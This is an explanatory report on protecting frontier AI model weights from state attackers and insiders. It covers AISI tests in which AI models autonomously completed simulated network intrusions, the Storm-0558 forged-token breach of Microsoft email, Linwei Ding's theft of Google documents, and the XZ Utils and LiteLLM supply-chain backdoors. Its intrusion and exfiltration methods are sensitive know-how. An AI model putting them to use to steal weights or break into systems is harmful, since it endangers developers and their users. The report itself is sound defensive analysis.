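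It is also doubtful that zero-days are exposed independently of one another. Kaspersky's investigation exposed all four at once, because the attackers had used them together on the same phones. Each use of a chain risks exposing all of it, so states tend to save their best chains for important targets, which could well include a frontier developer's weights.

### What AI changes

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding flaws and writing exploits for them. Some of the flaws the model had found were decades old, according to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*. The faulty font instruction in Triangulation had also lasted about thirty years. Anthropic gave access only to selected vendors and researchers so that they could improve their defences first.

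Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as powerful, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also tested it independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a prepared system. No model could solve any exercises at that level before April 2025.

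Such exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires many steps in a row. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, a model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.

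In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be chance, and it matters little to an attacker who can keep trying.

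The Last Ones was an easy target, however. Its builders had planted the weaknesses, and the model began with access to the network. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was given access.

### A network with no planted way in

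AISI then spent five months on a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate zones, a dedicated machine for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not plant any route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

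The prediction was wrong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Test | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
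| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this test is at least 78%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That cost is well within RAND's $1,000 limit for an OC1 operation.

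Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though without passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows little about getting in from outside.
- There was no security team, so it does not show whether the models could escape notice.
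- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software dated from before September 2026, so fixes for some of the weaknesses may already have existed.
- The models had to obtain an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), which is a narrower goal than moving terabytes of data out.

OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, as they could be for anyone who had stolen the weights. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects openly downloadable models to reach this level during 2027, in which case other attackers may not need to steal weights.

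AI agents have also attacked a real company. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, says that a model discovered new vulnerabilities on its own in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Can defenders empty the stock?

The optimistic argument is that each flaw has to be fixed only once. A state that has held a flaw for seven years loses it when the maker uses a good model to find and fix it. The maker also has the source code and the right to change it, while most attackers have neither. If AI raises the yearly discovery rate from 5.7% towards 50%, a stock of flaws built up over a decade loses most of its value within a few years.

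Some evidence suggests that AI can do this work cheaply. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, finalists' systems searched software containing 70 planted flaws. They found 54 (77%) and fixed 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* (August 2025). A year earlier, competing teams had found only 37%. The finalists left 27 flaws unfixed, but their systems were well behind the frontier by late 2026. AISI also used frontier models to search its own research platform, and in two weeks it found and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

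The pessimistic argument concerns what happens after someone finds a flaw. A fix protects only those who install it, and its release can show everyone else where the flaw was. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation by several groups is shrinking, and they suspect that Chinese operators now develop and share exploits faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's advice to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", while RAND's SL1 allows two weeks for ordinary updates.

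Both arguments can be right, because the discoveries that empty a state's stock of unknown flaws also give organisations more fixes to install. Suppose AI leads to 100 security fixes a year for the software a company uses. If the company takes two weeks to install each one, it has about four publicly known, unfixed flaws at any given moment (100 × 14/365). If it takes six hours, it has such a flaw only about 7% of the time. A company that takes two weeks may be worse off than before, because criminals can now use flaws that only a few states knew about.

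Even with AI, installing fixes within hours is hard because an update can break other software and some old equipment no longer receives updates. Models may also be worse at monitoring a network than at breaking into one. MSSP Alert reports a test in which they defended poorly, but Simbian, which ran the test, sells AI security products and has an interest in that result.

Haigh stressed that Zero Energy is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, and according to Diario TI he expects such attacks to be detectable. But detection helps only if the defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that starts when the office closes could be over before anyone returns. RAND requires someone qualified to be on call at all hours from SL2 upwards, but that person may not be able to stop an intruder within an hour.

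Faster discovery of vulnerabilities probably helps an AI developer facing a state attacker on balance, provided that the developer installs fixes quickly. It makes long exploit chains harder to assemble and depletes the exploit stockpiles of all but the best-supplied states. But the evidence on defence comes from software whose code the defenders could read and change. An undocumented chip feature, such as the one used in Triangulation, may be much harder for outsiders to find. A frontier developer can run its newest model on its own code before anyone else has access to that model, but it also depends on phones, routers and chips from other companies, and the Triangulation attackers got into Kaspersky through another company's product.

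## A stolen signing key: the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email

The US State Department also lost data through another company's product. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read department officials' email without having to break into the department's computers, because the mailboxes were on Microsoft's servers and the group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

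The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board brought together US officials and private experts to investigate major incidents. The review links Storm-0558 to the Chinese government and describes the group's aim as espionage.

The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts in the US, the UK and elsewhere. Shortly before the Secretary of State was due in Beijing, it got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, so the number of victims depended more on its choices than on Microsoft's defences. Microsoft believes the group picked few targets partly to avoid discovery.

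### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to a cloud service, a login system checks their password and second factor. It then gives their browser a token, a short record that names the user and serves as a pass for other services. The login system signs the token by using a secret signing key to compute a number from the token's contents that nobody without the key could compute. The mail server checks this signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures. If the signature is valid, the server opens the mailbox.

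Anyone who has the secret key can write a token in any user's name and sign it. They don't need the password or the second factor, because they never go through the login system that checks them, so changing passwords would not have kept Storm-0558 out.

### Four failures

Microsoft ran one login system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and another for companies and governments. The 2016 key belonged to the consumer system, so it should not have given access to government mailboxes. Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021.

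| What went wrong | How it happened | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 obtained the key | Unknown | Isolated storage for keys |
| The key still worked after seven years | Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. No alert warned staff about old keys. | Automatic replacement, or an alert about a key's age |
| Government mailboxes accepted a consumer key | The mail system did not check which kind of key had signed a token | A standard check in every application |
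| The mail system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued | It did not compare them with a record of issued tokens | Such a record, or a hidden mark in genuine tokens |

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains the third failure. In 2018 the company began publishing both kinds of public key in one list. It updated the instructions for developers but not the shared software for checking signatures. When the mail system switched to the common list in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that this software also checked the type of key.

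A stolen key can therefore open more accounts later than it could when it was taken. If Storm-0558 stole this one in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it would at first have opened only consumer email. A programming mistake by another team later let it open government email too.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department had paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of access to its mailboxes. Its analysts had three years' experience with suspicious access and had written their own alert rules. These rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", compared the applications that opened mailboxes with the usual pattern.

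On 15 June 2023 they saw anomalies, and the next day the rule set off several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been legitimate, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that day, about a month after the first known access on 15 May.

Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. It first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that one of its own keys had signed the tokens. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's NCSC spent two days collecting victims' devices. The group got into six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the department had raised the alarm. Microsoft disabled the key in the last week of June.

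Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the same licence. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June and could not examine what had happened earlier, because Microsoft had not collected those logs for customers without the licence. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, concluded from its own tests that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. This made the log an independent layer of defence that worked even against a forged login.

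The group also had to keep coming back for new mail, and each visit gave the analysts another chance to notice, whereas a thief who wants model weights may need only one visit.

### How the key got out

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it published the explanation it called most probable. In that account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and the crash dump, a snapshot of the system's memory, accidentally included the key. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

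Storm-0558 had broken into that network in 2021. Microsoft believes that the group infected the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, and the group captured a login token and used it to pose as the engineer. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key.

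Microsoft also never found a crash dump that contained the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that its published account was wrong, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In April 2025 it was still describing only the methods it suspected the group had used. The Board pointed out that a company can't know whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed a key if it doesn't know how the key was stolen.

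### The same weakness around model weights

A forged token let the group skip every step between entry and an account with access. The mail server accepted the token as the ambassador's own, so the group could read the ambassador's mail without breaking through a perimeter.

For model weights, the same weakness could lie in at least three places:

- **Decryption keys.** Encryption protects stored weights only until a key service releases the key to an approved program. An attacker who can pass for that program gets readable weights without breaking the encryption.
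- **Cloud administrators.** Some administrators can grant access to storage, create accounts or switch off logs. Someone who takes over such an account can give themselves permission to read the weights.
- **Shared login services.** If storage, monitoring and code review all trust one login service, a single forged identity can defeat all of them.

An attacker who can forge a token for any employee also weakens RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code, because they can log in as both people. The rule holds only if at least one approval depends on something outside the login service, such as a signature from a device the employee keeps.

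Although Microsoft never proved its crash-dump theory, AI developers have reason to check for the same problem. A memory snapshot from a crashed server could contain part of the model it was running, and engineers may copy the snapshot to an ordinary machine to diagnose the crash.

Attackers also steal long-lived tokens and keys from software vendors and use them to enter customers' systems (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The Fireworks key that gave access to Cursor's records in October 2026 fits this pattern.

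### How long intruders go unnoticed

Kutscher works for Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions for clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its 2025 investigations. The median time between an intrusion and its discovery, known as dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Dwell time averaged 393 days in cases that involved BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that attackers install on equipment such as network devices.

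If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 122 days would mean that one in eight espionage intrusions was still undiscovered after a year. Even two weeks, the median for all intrusions, may be long enough to copy a file.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. Criminals often announce themselves to demand a ransom, but spies have no reason to announce themselves. Excluding the cases in which attackers did so, victims found the evidence themselves about 60% of the time and outsiders alerted them about 40% of the time.

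These figures include only intrusions that someone discovered, so they make the most capable attackers look easier to catch than they are. Suppose nine intrusions last 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 30, 90, 122 and 400 days. The median is 14 days. If the three longest were never discovered, the median of the remaining six would be 11 days, which looks like an improvement even though the defenders did worse.

Deleted logs can also make an intrusion look shorter than it was. Mandiant warns that logs kept for the usual 90 days don't go back far enough to show how a year-long intrusion began. The Exchange Online intrusion may have started before 15 May, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so earlier evidence could have been deleted.

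The intrusion was discovered about a month after the first known use of the key, but if the group stole the key in 2021, the theft went unnoticed for about two years. The theft was discovered only because the group used the key on Microsoft's own systems. A state that runs stolen weights on its own machines does not expose the theft to the developer in this way.

### What Microsoft changed

In November 2023 Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work done by then at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Microsoft moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware and automated their replacement. It also moved the consumer signing service to confidential computing, and by November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign business logins as well.

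Microsoft is replacing its teams' separate token-validation software with a standard version to prevent another missed check. TechTarget reported that this version covered 73% of business login tokens for Microsoft's applications at the time of the first progress report. The share was 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% that November. Microsoft also aims to keep security logs for at least two years.

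Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, so much work probably remains.

All these figures come from Microsoft, and they measure how widely it has installed the controls, not how often attackers get past them. Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board, gives an outside view in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). He writes that he has seen significant effort by Microsoft, but that is weaker evidence than a failed attack would be. The 2023 intrusion exploited a missing check in the mail system, and even with high coverage, an attacker can look for the same mistake among the few per cent of tokens that the standard software does not yet validate.

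In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US attributes to Russian intelligence, had broken into sensitive corporate email accounts. It later said the group had also reached source code and internal systems. The episode shows that Microsoft was still exposed, but the programme was only months old, so we can't use it to judge the later reforms.

### Would better key handling have been enough?

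The Board judged that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Its best evidence is that other large cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked. After the 2009 Operation Aurora attacks, which investigators link to Storm-0558, Google rebuilt its login system to keep a record of issued tokens wherever possible. Amazon and Oracle had customers sign individual requests with their own keys, so no single stolen key could give access to every customer's data. The Board heard this from Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft has since adopted several similar measures, which suggests they were feasible.

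It is largely true that better storage and rotation (the regular replacement of keys) would have been enough for the 2016 key. If Microsoft had retired it on schedule, the key would have been useless in 2023. But rotation protects weights less well, because it only limits how long a stolen key remains valid. Storm-0558 wanted access to mail for weeks, whereas a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over an unrestricted one-gigabit connection. Even a key that the developer replaces every month would leave plenty of time for that.

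The effect of better storage is harder to judge because nobody knows how the intruders got the key. Hardware modules can make a key very difficult to copy, but an intruder who controls the signing service may still be able to use it to sign forged tokens. The Board also acknowledges limits to its own recommendations. Hardware modules may not be practical at every scale, records of issued tokens do not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, and attackers may learn to imitate the hidden marks.

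Hindsight also makes prevention look easier than it is. Investigators can work back from a successful attack to find several points where a control would have stopped it, but defenders have to find those points beforehand, for every route an attacker might take. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) argues that the worst failures rarely come from one missing control, and that determined attackers combine several smaller gaps. Microsoft has an interest in this view, which makes its own failure look less simple, but the four failures of 2023 fit it.

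Almost immediately after Storm-0558 could no longer use the stolen key, Microsoft saw it trying to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing emails. If Microsoft had protected the key properly, the group would probably have started with phishing or looked for another weakness in the login system.

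## Trusted people: Linwei Ding at Google and the XZ Utils backdoor

Storm-0558 had to forge tokens to pass for legitimate users, but insiders are legitimate users, so a login system that works correctly will let them in. RAND thinks a developer needs SL3 to stop insiders, and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it claims its ASL-3 security programme can stop.

Linwei Ding was an insider in the ordinary sense, a Google engineer who copied his employer's documents. A programmer using the name Jia Tan never worked for any of the intended victims, but gained the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a piece of free software, and then hid a backdoor (a secret way in) inside it.

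### Four documents a day

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500 files, and the later one at more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives 1,255 documents, totalling about 14,000 pages. That averages fewer than four documents a day, which is easy to miss in an engineer's normal traffic.

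The charges against Ding cover seven categories of trade secrets about Google's own AI chips, the machines and software built around those chips and the ones Google buys, and a network card that moves data quickly between servers. They do not mention model weights. A competitor could use such documents to build a better cluster for training its own models, but it would not get Gemini from them.

Google had more controls than many companies, and Ding got past them with simple methods.

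| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work required it could open the documents | Ding's work required it |
| A monitoring system logged certain transfers out of the network | He pasted the contents into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those |
| Google logged uploads to cloud storage | Google did not find his 2022 and 2023 uploads until December 2023 |
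| Google limited network access for staff travelling in China | He still uploaded files from China on 2 December 2023, but Google noticed |
| Staff had to scan a badge to enter buildings | Another employee scanned his |

Ding was in China in early December 2023, where he had been presenting his own start-up to investors. On 4, 6 and 8 December another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in the US, so the records showed him at work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* identifies this employee as Ding's former intern. Google had an alarm for accounts that logged in from one place while the owner's badge was scanned in another. The indictment does not say whether the alarm went off.

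### What exposed him

Google detected the upload of 2 December and questioned Ding within a week. He told the investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his ties to two Chinese companies. One had offered him a job as chief technology officer in June 2022 at about $14,800 a month, and he had founded the other.

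Ding kept his network access for another three weeks. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did this after signing the statement.

Google cut off Ding's access, searched his network history and watched the footage from the door only after it learned, on 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. In the search it found the old uploads, 587 days after the first one. The median time to detect an espionage intrusion is 122 days, according to Mandiant.

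Google already had most of the evidence. If it had searched its logs from the previous year and a half on 8 December, it would probably have exposed Ding before he downloaded the files. The company seems to have treated the upload it caught as a single lapse.

### Convictions, an acquittal and a year in prison

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

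Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions in August. The government's evidence of dealings with Chinese state bodies came from the last months of 2023, but the thefts it had charged ended that April. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. In the judge's view, Ding had at most come to want to make money from the Chinese government.

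On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the seven remaining counts. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge rejected a sentence of zero to six months as too light, and ordered two years of supervised release and over $189,000 in restitution. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

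Courts can be much harsher. The US Department of Justice reports that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files, some on detecting missile launches, received 46 months in prison. The prospect of prison may deter someone who hopes to get rich, but it does less to deter an employee who expects to be abroad before anyone notices. Ding, for example, had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

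So, according to the court record, Ding acted for himself. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went unnoticed for 19 months. An insider backed by an intelligence service would have better advice on what to take and when to stop. However, engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs, while hardly anyone has to read raw weights, and two terabytes of weights are too large to paste into a notes app.

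### Two years of work on a compression library

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and most versions of Linux include it. Linux runs most of the world's servers, including the ones AI companies use to train their models. In 2021 one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ. The programmer Russ Cox has used public emails and code records to reconstruct what happened next.

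Jia Tan sent Collin a first, harmless improvement in October 2021, and more after that. In the spring of 2022 two other accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, began complaining on the XZ mailing list that the project was moving too slowly. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

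The two accounts had almost no other history on the internet, and many researchers believe that whoever was behind Jia Tan created them. If so, the impatient users pressuring Collin and the candidate offering to help him were on the same side.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code without asking for approval, and in March 2023 published a release of XZ for the first time. The work looked normal for almost another year, until Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor on 24 February 2024.

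Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive that Linux distributors download, but not in the public code repository, where other programmers would look. On some versions of Linux, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely (SSH) also loads XZ's library. On those systems, the hidden code altered the login check so that anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the server without an account.

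### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software on a preliminary version of Debian Linux when he noticed that logins were using too much processing time and taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release.

The backdoor had by then reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and a few other systems, but not the stable versions that most companies run. Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 were due about four weeks later, and companies often keep an Ubuntu release of that kind for years. The day before Freund's post, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the newest XZ. If the backdoor had not slowed logins down, it might well have shipped. Someone might still have found it later, since automated tests at Red Hat, which supports Fedora, had already produced odd errors. But by then it could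 have been on a very large number of servers.

Nobody has established who Jia Tan is, or whether the name belongs to one person or a team. Many researchers suspected a state because Jia Tan worked patiently for more than two years with no visible income. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Most timestamps in the code fit an East Asian time zone and a few fit an Eastern European one, but Jia Tan could have set them to anything.

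### An employee and a supplier nobody hired

Ding's account could already read what he wanted, so he began at the third of the four steps of a theft. His access was limited to one company and would have ended with his job. Jia Tan was attempting the first step, entry, but into thousands of organisations at once. A developer whose servers ran the affected version would still have had some protection if those servers did not accept logins from outside. An intruder who got in would still have had to find the weights.

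The two cases also call for different defences. Google could interview Ding, read his logs and lock his laptop. An AI developer that installed XZ would not have employed Jia Tan and would probably never have heard the name. It couldn't have vetted the author of every component, since a modern server runs code written by thousands of strangers.

Other attackers have used both routes since. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans and hold remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her house so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme was meant to raise money for North Korea, and it brought in over $17 million. A state can use the same method to place people in jobs that give them access to confidential information.

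In March 2026 attackers published two doctored versions of LiteLLM, a package that programmers use to connect their software to many AI models. These versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the attack to a compromised security scanner that their project ran automatically.

Developers also have to trust contractors. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, without authorisation. The group could send the model requests but did not get its weights, and Anthropic could end that kind of access by closing an account. But a developer that gives partners copies of a model's weights depends on the partners' staff just as Anthropic depended on the contractor.

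### Six countermeasures and four kinds of insider

Unlike a thief, a coerced employee may be honest, well paid and loyal, and still give in when someone threatens their family. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work, also gives Chinese intelligence services a legal way to apply pressure. Good pay and the threat of prison do little to counter such pressure.

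| Measure | Careless employee | Thief acting alone | Coerced employee | Two colluding employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Fewer chances of a mistake | Fewer possible thieves | Fewer targets, but easier ones to identify | Far fewer possible pairs |
| Two-person approval | A colleague may catch the error | Works if the colleague really checks | The attacker must coerce two people | No protection |
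| Interfaces without a copy function | Prevents stray copies | Works unless the thief finds a flaw | The employee has nothing to hand over | Works unless the pair control the interface |
| Vetting | Little effect | Finds false identities and past offences | May reveal debts or threats | Must catch at least one of them |
| Monitoring | Catches many mistakes | Catches unusual copying if someone follows it up | The same | Weak if one of them runs it |
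| Signed and reproducible software | Keeps out imitation packages | Exposes some hidden changes | The same | Little effect if both can approve code |

Fewer people and two-person approval reinforce each other. Take again the illustrative rate of one thief per thousand people a year, with independent decisions.

| People with access | Chance of at least one thief | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
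| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

A rule that takes two thieves to break cuts the risk by a factor of about twenty with 100 people, but by little more than half with 1,000. These figures somewhat overstate the rule's benefit, because colluding employees do not choose independently. An intelligence service that has recruited one person can ask who else might be open to an offer.

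Careless approval does even more damage. If colleagues approve half of all requests without looking, a single thief succeeds half the time, and the risk with 100 people rises from 0.5% back to 5%. People readily do small favours for someone they know, as the employee who scanned Ding's badge did.

A two-person rule also requires the second approver to be a real, separate person. XZ had no rule that two people approve a release, but if it had, Jia Tan might have supplied the second approver. An account called Hans Jansen contributed code that the backdoor later relied on, and then asked Debian to adopt the new version. Approvals mean more inside a company, because the company has met its employees. The North Korean cases suggest that remote employers cannot assume they have met the people they employ.

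### What the restrictions cost researchers

If 100 researchers each make three changes a day and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each change, the reviews take 150 hours, almost a fifth of the team's working day. A developer would do better to reserve the rule for code that can read or move the weights, and for changes to permissions and logs. Reviewers are also more likely to read the requests if they get five a week instead of fifty.

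Interfaces without a copy function look like the strongest of the six measures, because they do not depend on staff being trustworthy. They also protect staff, since there is little point in threatening someone who cannot copy the weights. But the people who build and repair the interface can get around it, so changes to it also need two-person approval.

Most employees, who only need answers from a model, would hardly notice such an interface. It would be a much bigger burden for researchers who study how a model works inside, because each new tool they write would need a security review before use. If the queue gets long, people will look for ways around it, and an unofficial copy of the weights on a convenient machine would defeat the interface's purpose. Some of the researchers who would lose access work on making models safe, so the restriction would slow safety research as well as new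 products.

### Software from strangers

A digital signature on software shows who released it. Jia Tan was authorised to release XZ, so a signature check would have passed. An attacker with stolen publishing credentials can also pass such a check, as the LiteLLM case suggests.

Reproducible software goes further because several parties can build it independently from the same source code and check that the results are identical down to the last bit. A mismatch exposes tampering on a build machine. But everyone who built XZ from the release archive would have got the same backdoor, so their builds would have matched. Building from the public repository, which lacked the script that activated the backdoor, might have worked, as might comparing the repository with the archive. Even then, a reviewer would have had to pick out one malicious script among mostly normal differences.

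Waiting to install updates would have kept out both malicious packages. Freund exposed XZ's backdoor after five weeks, and the doctored LiteLLM versions were gone within hours. But waiting conflicts with the NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A company can install security fixes at once and delay other updates for two months, which would have kept out XZ 5.6.0, an ordinary update. This helps only partly, because someone who controls a project can label a malicious release an urgent fix. Removing software that a server doesn't need avoids the conflict, as does keeping remote logins away from the machines that hold weights.

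### Vetting, monitoring and suspicion by nationality

A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably not have stopped him. According to prosecutors, his uploads began three years later, and the Chinese job offer came a few weeks after that. Repeated checks on outside jobs and company directorships might have worked better, since his start-up was seeking investors. A draft standard for SL5 proposes clearances for staff, which would go further than most private employers do.

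Monitoring can detect changes in employees after they are hired, but when thieves are rare, most of its alarms are false. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a thief, and the system flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. More than nine in ten of the people it flags will be innocent. Investigators therefore need to be able to clear people quickly without harming their careers. They also need to investigate each case thoroughly, as Google's first conversation with Ding shows.

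Ding's case does not justify narrowing the list by nationality, although he is a Chinese national. Even if employees from one country were ten times as likely to steal as everyone else, more than 99% of them would be innocent at the rate assumed here. Such a filter would also miss Americans like Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba.

The US has tried something close to it. The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin under the first Trump administration's China Initiative. Rights groups criticised the initiative, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. In Ding's case, a senior FBI official said after the verdict that he had stolen "on behalf of China's government", but seven months later the judge found too little evidence that he had meant to benefit that government.

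AI developers would also lose staff through such suspicion. MacroPolo, a US think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the US. A developer can ask everyone with access to the weights, whatever their nationality, about foreign contacts, debts and threats, and offer help to those who report pressure.

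Whether people report pressure depends on how they expect their employer to react. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $1 million to plant malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents arrested the man before he could carry out the plan. An employee who already feels suspected because of their background has more reason to keep quiet about an offer like this.

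## Anthropic's ASL-3 security programme and whom it leaves out

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses many of the measures that RAND recommends against insiders, but it does not claim that they would stop every employee. It activated its ASL-3 security programme in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the main controls and the attackers they are meant to stop.

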